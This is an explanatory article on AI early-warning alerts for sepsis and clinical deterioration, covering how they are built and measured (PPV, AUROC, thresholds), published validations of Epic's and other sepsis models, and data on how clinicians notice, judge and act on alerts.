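# How clinicians respond to AI early-warning alerts, and how alert fatigue and population shift affect their trust

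## What is an AI early-warning alert?

An AI early-warning alert is a message that hospital software sends to staff when a model's risk score for a patient crosses a set threshold. The software computes the score from the patient's electronic health record, including the pulse, temperature and blood pressure that nurses enter, laboratory results, age, diagnoses and drugs. Most of these alerts concern sepsis (life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection) or deterioration (a worsening that leads to intensive care transfer, cardiac arrest or death). Hospitals use them to bring a nurse or doctor to the patient sooner.

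### Why hours matter, and why the early signs are easy to miss

Sepsis starts with an infection, often an ordinary one in the lungs or urinary tract. The body's response then goes wrong and injures its own organs. Blood pressure falls, the kidneys make less urine, and the patient becomes confused. Zhang, Kirchler and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, cite estimates of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide, about a fifth of all deaths.

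Delayed treatment is associated with higher mortality. Zhang and colleagues report that the risk of death rises 4–7% for each hour without antibiotics, and *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a review of hospital treatment pathways, cites studies that found 7–9%. The higher figures come from observational studies, which compare patients whom doctors happened to treat early with those they treated late. Those groups differ in other ways. A patient with a vague illness tends to wait longer and may also be harder to save, so we can't attribute the whole difference in mortality to the delay.

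The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international collaboration that writes treatment guidelines, recommends giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour, to adults with probable sepsis or possible septic shock (the most severe form, in which the circulation fails). If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guideline allows up to three hours so that doctors can investigate first. If infection is unlikely, it suggests withholding the drugs and monitoring the patient closely. It rates the certainty of the evidence for all this advice as very low. The advice to withhold drugs is relevant to alerts because a false alarm, besides taking a few minutes of a nurse's time, can lead to antibiotics for someone who has no infection.

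No test can show for certain whether a patient has sepsis. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) describe it in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* as a syndrome, a cluster of signs that doctors interpret together, and warn that the organ damage may be hidden at first. Laboratories seldom confirm an infection before treatment has to start, and cultures eventually grow a microbe in only 30–40% of cases. Fever and a fast pulse also occur in many other conditions. Diagnosis is harder still in emergency departments, where patients arrive and leave quickly and doctors must keep track of many cases at once.

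Deterioration has more causes, including bleeding, a clot in the lung, a failing heart and sepsis itself. On an ordinary ward, a nurse may measure a stable patient's vital signs only every few hours, and the patient can get much worse between measurements.

### One alert, from the record to the bedside

A hypothetical 72-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 2 p.m. a nurse records a temperature of 38.2°C, a heart rate of 104 and a respiratory rate of 22. Half an hour later, the laboratory reports a blood result showing that his kidneys are working less well than the day before. These findings would cause little alarm after major surgery.

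The software reads new entries in the patient's record and recomputes the risk score. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of sepsis models for emergency departments and found five inputs in more than half of them: temperature, respiratory rate, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and age. Records always have gaps, which developers fill in various ways. A simple one is to carry the last value forward, so an afternoon score can depend partly on a blood test from the early morning.

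If his score rises from 0.15 to 0.42 and the hospital has set its threshold at 0.40, the alert fires. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also flags more patients who do not have it, so the people who choose the threshold must weigh missed patients against false alarms. At Johns Hopkins, whose system is described below, the team set a separate threshold for each hospital, at the level that would have caught 80% of past sepsis cases there.

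The alert may go to the bedside nurse, the doctor in charge, or a response team that covers the whole hospital. Some hospitals have a nurse check first and pass the alert to a doctor only if the patient is confused or shows signs of a new or worsening infection.

The doctor may examine the man, agree that he could have sepsis, and order cultures and antibiotics. She may instead decide that the operation explains his numbers and record that the alert needs no action, which is a dismissal. If nobody opens the message, the alert is unanswered. Researchers have to count unanswered alerts separately from dismissals, because only a dismissal records a clinician's judgement. However, a doctor who notices the alert and treats the patient without clicking anything in the tool looks the same in the logs as a doctor who never saw it.

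A prediction can lower mortality only if it changes how staff monitor or treat the patient, as Joseph and Kaplan (2025) point out in *Predicting pediatric sepsis*, a commentary on a model for children's intensive care.

### Pop-ups and icons, rules and learned models

Alerts differ in how much they interrupt clinicians. An interruptive alert stops clinicians' work until they respond. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes one for sepsis at Penn State's medical center in Hershey, Pennsylvania (CDS is clinical decision support, the general name for such software). A window appears every time a clinician opens the chart of an adult who meets the alert's criteria. The clinician can go on to the chart without acting, open an "advisor" that gathers test results and offers treatment orders, or pick a reason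 why the patient does not need treatment, such as a recent operation. Picking a reason silences the alert for a while, but the screen doesn't show this.

A passive display shows an alert without interrupting staff, as an icon beside the patient's name in a list or a number in a column. Staff look at it when they choose, so it takes almost no attention but can go unnoticed. A pop-up is hard to miss, but it takes attention even when it is wrong.

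What produces the alert is a separate matter from how it appears. The Penn State alert follows fixed rules that experts wrote down, among them the criteria for SIRS, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome. A patient meets these with any two of four signs:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 a minute
- a respiratory rate above 20 a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
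- a white blood cell count that is abnormally high or low, or many immature white cells

The man on the surgical ward has three of them, as do many patients who are recovering normally. Other fixed scores, such as the widely used early-warning scores NEWS and MEWS, add up points for each abnormal vital sign and prompt action when the total passes a set threshold.

For a learned model, developers instead take thousands of past records in which they know who went on to have sepsis, and fit a formula that best separates those patients from the rest. The formula can weigh dozens of inputs at once and treat a pulse of 104 differently in a 25-year-old and a 72-year-old. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, learned models separated the patients better than fixed scores did. The drawback is that the formula is fitted to the hospital and patients the records came from. Only learned models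 are AI in the current sense, but staff see both kinds of alert on the same screens, and research on how clinicians react to one is often useful for understanding the other.

Four learned systems recur in the research:

- **The Epic Sepsis Model.** Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offers this model inside its record software, so a hospital can switch it on without building anything. The original version is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of entries in the record that the software converts into a risk.
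- **TREWS.** The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System comes from Johns Hopkins, which introduced it at five hospitals in and around Maryland from 2018. It marks patients with an icon, shows which factors led to the alert, and asks the clinician to enter whether the patient has sepsis.
- **Sepsis Watch.** Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built this deep-learning system on its own patients' records and began using it in the emergency department in 2018. Nurses from a response team monitor the scores on a dashboard and telephone the emergency doctor about patients at high risk.
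- **The Epic Deterioration Index.** This model, also from Epic Systems, scores adult inpatients from 0 to 100 for the risk of intensive care transfer, cardiac arrest or death. It covers worsening from any cause, so a high score does not tell staff what is wrong.

### How to measure whether alerts are right

Suppose that a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have or will soon have sepsis. The numbers are invented.

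| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Alert stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alert fires, here 80% (40 of 50). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not fire, here 90% (855 of 950). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has, or will soon have, the condition, here only about 30% (40 of 135). Staff therefore answer more than three alerts for each patient correctly flagged for sepsis, and about seven in ten alerts are false.

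PPV depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, an alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would fire for 16 of them and for 98 others, and the PPV would drop to 14%. PPV also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. If each of the 95 patients without sepsis in the table sets off three alerts during a stay, and each of the 40 correctly flagged patients sets off one before treatment begins, then 30% of the patients with alerts have sepsis but only 12% of the alerts are correct.

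All of these figures are for one threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the model across every possible threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 50 patients with sepsis and 950 without it form 47,500 such pairs, and a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would rank about 40,400 of them correctly. Because the AUROC compares one patient from each group, it doesn't depend on how rare sepsis is, so a model can have a high AUROC and a low PPV. For rare conditions, Joseph and Kaplan prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how the PPV (also called precision) changes with the threshold.

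Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If the model gave the 135 patients with alerts an average risk of 60%, it predicted 81 cases among them but only 40 occurred, so it overestimated their risk. It could still have an excellent AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank patients. Halving every score would keep the same ranking, but with the alert threshold fixed at 0.40, patients who originally scored between 0.40 and 0.80 would no longer trigger alerts.

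### What counts as a true case

Researchers decide afterwards, from the records, which patients had sepsis, and they have no single agreed way to do it. The table shows the 50 sepsis cases as if they were known for certain.

*Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Electronic Health Records*, a systematic review of prediction models, describes two competing definitions of sepsis in adults. The older one, Sepsis-2, requires an infection and at least two criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). Sepsis-3, which Singer and colleagues published in 2016, requires an infection and organ dysfunction, measured by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. An infected patient whose total rises by at least 2 points has sepsis under this definition.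 About 10% of patients with suspected infection and a score of at least 2 die in hospital.

Singer and colleagues dropped SIRS from the definition of sepsis because its criteria produced both false positives and false negatives. Many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever having an infection, while in Australia and New Zealand one in eight patients who entered intensive care with an infection and new organ failure did not meet them. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign still lists SIRS, along with NEWS and MEWS, among the tools it recommends for screening adults in hospital. I think the two decisions are consistent, because false positives are more acceptable in a screening tool than in a definition.

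To apply Sepsis-3 to old records, researchers need a stand-in for infection. They usually count a patient as infected if a doctor took cultures and gave antibiotics within a few days of each other, so the label depends partly on what doctors did. A patient whose infection nobody suspected isn't counted as a missed case. An alert that leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics can also raise the chance that it is counted as correct. Other studies use the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign for billing. Zhang and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.93 for models that predicted code-based sepsis, against 0.87 for all models together, but the models and patients differed, so the label may not explain the gap. Studies also differ on whether an alert counts as correct when it fires after the doctor has already started treatment.

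Deterioration is easier to label because transfers, arrests and deaths are recorded with a time. But a transfer to intensive care depends on a free bed and a doctor's decision as well as on the patient's condition.

Sepsis-3 covers only adults. For children, *International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Phoenix criteria, based on more than 3 million hospital encounters at ten sites on four continents. A child with suspected infection has sepsis if they score 2 or more points on a scale covering the lungs, circulation, blood clotting and brain. Blood pressure cut-offs depend on age, so a mean arterial pressure of 35 mm Hg adds no points for a two-week-old but 2 points for a teenager. The criteria exclude newborns still in hospital after birth and premature babies who have not yet reached what would have been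 week 37 of the pregnancy.

Schlapbach and colleagues did not design Phoenix for screening or early identification. The score measures organ dysfunction that is already overt, and some of its points come from treatments, such as a ventilator or drugs that support blood pressure. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children*, a test on 6,232 children with suspected sepsis from outside the hospital, found that almost half of those who died in hospital had not met the criteria. Researchers can use Phoenix to label past cases and as a target for training models, but hospitals need a separate tool to catch sepsis in children early.

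## How often is an alert right?

Most sepsis alerts are false. In tests of the Epic Sepsis Model at American hospitals, about 5% to 31% of patients who set off an alert had sepsis at some point in their stay. If an alert counts as right only when sepsis follows within a few hours, the figures drop below 10%. Some of these errors come from weaknesses in the model, but even a good model would produce mostly false alarms because few hospital patients have sepsis.

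### Why a rare condition yields mostly false alarms

The PPV depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition. True alerts make up a fraction of all patients equal to sensitivity × prevalence. False alerts come from the patients without the condition, a fraction of 1 − prevalence, and the alert fires for 1 − specificity of them. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the formula:

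PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Zhang and colleagues pooled results from emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 85%. If both stay fixed, the PPV changes with prevalence as follows.

| Prevalence of sepsis | PPV | Alerted patients per true case |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 7% | 28% | 3.6 |
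| 3.3% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 5% | 20 |

In every row, an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by the same factor, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is about 5 here. At a prevalence of 3.3%, the odds are 1 to 29 before the alert and roughly 1 to 6 after it. The alert is informative, but the patient still probably doesn't have sepsis. For half of the alerts to be right at that prevalence, specificity would have to rise from 85% to about 97% with no loss of sensitivity. Sepsis is usually even rarer among children.

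### The Michigan validation of 2021

The best-known test of a sepsis alert concerns the original Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic has since replaced. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The score, which runs from 0 to 100, reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 hospitalisations. Of these, 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 did not. The score stayed below the threshold in the other 1,709 hospitalisations with sepsis.

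| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), and the positive predictive value (PPV) was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis, even if they assessed each patient only once.

Rarity explains only part of this. A model with the sensitivity and specificity that Zhang and colleagues pooled would have had a PPV of about 27% at Michigan, where sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalisations. The Michigan alert less than doubled the odds of sepsis. It fired for 33% of sepsis cases, and its AUROC of 0.63 describes only how well the scores ranked patients. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*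 wrongly describes the model as 63% effective at detecting sepsis early.

An alert can help most when the doctor has not yet acted. Wong and colleagues found that the alert flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases, and there was one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

### Epic's objections, and the dispute over definitions

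Epic rejected the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It called the Michigan set-up hypothetical because the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital needs before it switches the model on. It also considered the threshold too low for most staff. Epic argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that attending doctors and nurses should have a higher one with fewer false alarms. It cited the 183 patients as evidence of the model's value, since doctors might otherwise have missed them.

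The complaint about the threshold is weak. Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8, and a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen 6 for its alerts. A higher threshold would have raised the PPV but pushed the sensitivity below 33%. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Tuning might have improved the AUROC, though we can't tell from the Michigan data by how much.

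Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the same model. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which rely more on signs of organ dysfunction. Singh objected that Epic had measured how well the model predicts sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, which is of little use to a hospital. He did not say that Epic had done its analysis incorrectly.

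### A model trained on the moment doctors acted

If a doctor suspects sepsis at 3 p.m. and orders blood cultures and antibiotics, the training data mark 3 p.m. as the onset. Developers then fit the formula to give high scores to records that resemble this patient's around that time. Such records contain traces of the doctor's suspicion, such as extra blood tests. The original Epic model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor was already treating the patient. A test that dates sepsis to a later moment, when the laboratory results meet the formal criteria, would count that rise as a successful prediction. When information about the answer gets into the inputs in this way, researchers call it label leakage.

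Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the original model depended on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. In 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they looked for the first sign that a clinician was considering sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then scored the same model three times, each time with less of the record.

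| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When only its scores from before the first order were counted, the model ranked patients no better than guessing. Its PPV was 5%, about what staff would get by picking patients at random. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concluded that AI predictions did not yet seem to get more out of patient data than clinicians do.

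The bottom row is a severe test. It gives the model less of each patient's record, and the first sign in 47% of cases was an order for a lactate test, which doesn't prove that anybody suspected sepsis. An alert might also help after a doctor has taken cultures, by speeding up the antibiotics. But in a more lenient test, which ignored the diagnostic orders and cut the record only at the first antibiotics or fluids, Kamran and colleagues still found an AUROC of just 0.55.

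### Six hours or the whole stay

The share of alerts that count as right depends as much on how far ahead of sepsis an alert may fire as on how sepsis is defined. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the original model in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston, Texas, throughout 2023. Of 145,885 encounters, 7,183 set off an alert at the threshold of 6. The researchers judged these alerts both by whether the patient had sepsis at any time in the encounter and by whether sepsis began within six hours after the alert.

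| | Whole encounter | Within six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts counted as right | 2,253 | 550 |
| Alerts counted as false | 4,930 | 6,633 |
| PPV | 31.4% | 7.6% |
| Sensitivity | 41.5% | 14.7% |

Both columns have the same number of alerts. They differ in how they classify 1,703 patients who had an alert and had sepsis, but not in that order or not within six hours. The narrower count treats their alerts as false. It also excludes these patients from the sepsis cases used to calculate sensitivity, which would be 10% if they were included.

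Whether those 1,703 alerts were wrong depends on what a hospital wants from them. An alert that fires two hours after onset is for a patient who does have sepsis, but it gives no advance warning. An alert that fires a day before onset may be useful, or it may have fired for an unrelated reason before the patient caught an infection. Calculating PPV over the whole stay counts both kinds of alert as correct.

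In Houston, the median lead time, the interval between the alert and the onset of sepsis, was zero. In half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after onset, and the middle 80% of lead times ranged from almost seven hours after onset to twelve hours before it. The pop-up appeared only when a clinician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, which may explain part of the delay.

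The six-hour figures are less certain than the others. Ostermayer and colleagues count 550 cases of sepsis within six hours after an alert in one passage and 1,126 in another, without reconciling the two. With the larger number, the PPV would be about 16%, still half the whole-encounter figure. The alert was also live throughout the study, so it may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

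### The newer Epic model

The weak results for the original model extend beyond Michigan and Houston. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), at the New York hospital system Northwell Health, combined outside tests of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the whole range Epic had reported. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. The average also rests on only three studies, two of which used data from overlapping years at the same Michigan hospital.

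Epic replied in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. All three sepsis studies had done so. In 2022 the company released a second version, a gradient-boosted model (one that adds up many small decision trees), which hospitals can refit to their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 adult encounters in four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition. All four systems had refitted the model before switching it on. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alert fired for 60% of sepsis cases.

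| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, per score, sepsis within 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Median lead time before onset | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |

The newer model is clearly better than the original, which on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, a PPV of 7% to 14%. When the researchers ignore everything after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the newer model's AUROC falls only to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. These results address much of Kamran and colleagues' criticism of the original.

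Even so, at least 74% of the patients with alerts did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity of the four, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria that early without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site, and a hospital would have had no reliable warning for them. The alerts were also live and could have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models.

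Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis began within 12 hours of each score above the threshold. It did for only one in 21 to 35 of these scores. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, but hospitals can silence repeat alerts, so staff would not see an alert for every high score. Silencing repeats for eight hours after each alert cut the number of alerts substantially, but the PPV stayed low.

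*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Boston area, suggests that silencing repeat alerts can worsen a model's performance. It tested the newer model, without refitting, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system. Clinicians didn't see the scores, so the alerts couldn't have influenced who was treated. When each hospitalisation was counted once, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When every score was counted separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think that early false alerts were common in patients who later developed sepsis, and that the silence then covered the hours when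 a warning would have been useful.

The per-hospitalisation figure looks better partly because of which score researchers use for each patient. For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so they did not count a false alert two days earlier. For a patient without sepsis, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, so the score had little time to cross the threshold.

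The gap isn't always this wide. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was about 0.67 whether it was calculated from each patient's highest score or from every hourly score, and 0.61 when it was calculated from one score at a fixed time before onset. The per-patient and per-score figures are both valid. The first is useful to a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, and the second is closer to what a nurse experiences if the alert can interrupt her at any hour.

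### What a higher threshold costs

A hospital that raises the threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more cases, and results for the Epic Deterioration Index show by how much. The index's pooled AUROC in the Northwell analysis was 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests, so its ranking of patients is less disputed than the original sepsis model's. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five other scores on 362,926 patient encounters. Patel and colleagues list their results for two thresholds.

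| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 50% | 91% | 6% |
| 54 | 24% | 98% | 14% |

For every 100 deteriorations, the lower threshold would produce about 830 alerts, 50 of them right, and the higher threshold would produce about 170, 24 of them right. Using the higher threshold would spare staff about four-fifths of the alerts, but 26 more patients would deteriorate without an alert.

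A higher threshold can also delay an alert, because a score that climbs as the patient gets worse reaches 54 later than 41. At the threshold for high risk, the median lead time of the Epic index was one hour. TechTarget reported on a comparison of the original Epic sepsis model with SIRS and SOFA. At thresholds of 8 to 10, the model had better specificity but missed more cases, and clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

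Only a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, a learned model called eCART had a PPV more than 60% higher, in relative terms, than the Epic index at the moderate- and high-risk thresholds. Its median lead time at the high-risk threshold was 11 hours. NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, also outperformed the index, with a PPV at least 20% higher and a lead time of 8 hours. A learned model is therefore not always better than a simple score.

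The same threshold can also perform differently across age groups. At Tufts, a threshold of 25 gave a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 68% in patients over 69, but 35% and 99% in those under 34. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, yet the PPV was lower, at 14% against 23% in the younger group, because so many older patients without sepsis reached the threshold.

Kamran and colleagues cite a PPV of 60% from earlier work as a reasonable balance between false alarms and useful warnings. At the four health systems' average prevalence of 3.3% and a sensitivity of 60%, reaching that PPV would require a specificity of nearly 99%. The newer Epic model had a specificity of 83% to 96%.

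A hospital doesn't have to aim for 60%, though. Patel and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by net benefit, which weighs the benefit of true alerts against the harm of false ones. If a true alert brings benefit B and a false one does harm H, an alert is worth sending when the patient's risk is above H ÷ (B + H). A hospital that would accept nine needless checks to find one case should alert at a risk of 10%. A response team whose job is to check patients can use a lower threshold than a doctor in the middle of other work, which is the sound part of Epic's objection to the Michigan study.

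To apply the rule, the hospital must know what risk each score stands for. The newer Epic score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability. In the four health systems, the threshold that flagged 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copies another's threshold may therefore get a very different number of alerts.

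## What do clinicians do when an alert fires?

Clinicians respond to most sepsis alerts, but they disagree with many of them and often do not change the patient's care. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) found that providers (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) at five Johns Hopkins hospitals recorded a judgement on 89% of alerts and agreed with 38% of those they judged. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) surveyed staff about a different sepsis alert. Of those who replied, 30% of nurses and 9% of providers said the alert had changed how they managed the patient. The percentages in the two studies differ partly because they measure different steps of the response.

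### Noticing, opening, judging and acting

A full response has four steps: a clinician notices the alert, opens it, judges whether it is right, and changes the patient's care. The response can fail at any step. The doctor of the 72-year-old man on the surgical ward might overlook the icon beside his name. She might open the alert, find a pulse and temperature she already knew about, and close it without entering anything. Or she might record that he has sepsis but leave for an emergency before ordering antibiotics.

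Hospital software is best at recording when a clinician opens an alert and enters a judgement about it, because both involve clicks. It doesn't record whether anyone looked at the alert icon. It does record orders for cultures and antibiotics, but the doctor may have placed them for reasons unrelated to the alert.

Clinicians may act on an alert before they acknowledge it. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes a small randomised trial in an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Jacksonville, Florida. The 23 participating clinicians acknowledged all 48 of their sepsis alerts by logging in to the record system. The median delay was 102 minutes for alerts sent by pager and 169 minutes for alerts on the screen, and one acknowledgement took more than 34 hours. The researchers doubt that these times show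 when clinicians learned of the alerts, because they think clinicians often looked after the patient first and logged in later. Among patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments, about four in ten acknowledgements came after the treatment was complete.

An alert can also get lost before anyone can notice it. The Mayo trial was meant to test smartphones too, but the software failed to detect the necessary app on the clinicians' phones, so all 22 alerts assigned to phones went to pagers.

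At two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, a deep-learning model called COMPOSER sends a pop-up to the patient's nurse. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) found that nurses closed only 5.9% of the pop-ups without choosing a reply. In about 55% of cases they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". That reply records what the nurse intended to do, so it doesn't show whether she reached the doctor or whether the doctor agreed.

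All of these studies could report a "response rate", but they would mean different things by it.

| Alert | Who answered | What counted as a response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | Providers | Entering whether the patient has sepsis, at any time | 89% |
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Emergency nurses | Choosing any reply in the pop-up | 94% |
| Mayo Clinic intensive care | Clinicians who had volunteered | Logging in to acknowledge the alert | 100% |
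| Early Warning System 2.0, Philadelphia | Nurses and providers who returned a survey | Reporting a change in management | 30% and 9% |

Response rates calculated from a single log can vary almost as widely, depending on what counts as a response. The TREWS rate drops from 89% to 53% if only judgements within an hour count, and to 27% if only alerts that a provider confirmed within three hours count.

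The response rate also depends on which alerts researchers count. The Mayo system produced 69 alerts during the trial, but the researchers counted only those for patients whom a participating clinician had claimed at the start of a shift. Including repeat alerts can also change the rate. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, a study of a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, counted 895 alerts for 406 patients over three months, and 54% of the alerts were repeats. If staff had responded to every first alert and ignored every repeat, they would have responded for every patient but to only 46% of the alerts.

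Henry and colleagues compare the 89% response rate for TREWS alerts with rates of 6–45% for earlier decision-support tools. Those tools covered many clinical tasks, and studies of them counted responses in different ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much better TREWS did.

### Two years of TREWS alerts

The TREWS study covers April 2018 to March 2020, with hospitals joining one after another. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%). The researchers later identified sepsis in 9,805 encounters, using criteria close to Sepsis-3, and the alert had fired for 82% of these. These figures come from the preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a peer-reviewed version in 2022.

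Providers did not have to respond to the icon. Those who opened it could enter whether they believed the patient currently had sepsis, and 1,965 providers did so at least once.

| Time since the alert | All alerts evaluated | Alerts on patients with sepsis evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 53% | 54% |
| Within 3 hours | 73% | 74% |
| Within 6 hours | 79% | 81% |
| At any time | 89% | 95% |

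Providers evaluated alerts barely faster when the patient had sepsis, so they do not seem to have picked out the obvious cases first. They evaluated one alert in ten more than six hours after it fired, too late for the evaluation to lead to early treatment.

Clinicians' judgements can be compared with the later sepsis label. Henry and colleagues report the totals and the numbers for patients with sepsis. Subtracting the second from the first gives the numbers for patients without sepsis.

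| Provider's response | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 | 51% |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 | 13% |
| Unanswered | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 | 13% |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 | 25% |

A patient with an alert had a 25% chance of having sepsis. The chance was 51% when a provider confirmed the alert, so providers were adding information of their own. They also dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis. Of every 100 sepsis cases in the five hospitals, the alert fired for 82, and providers evaluated the alert for 78 and confirmed it for 55.

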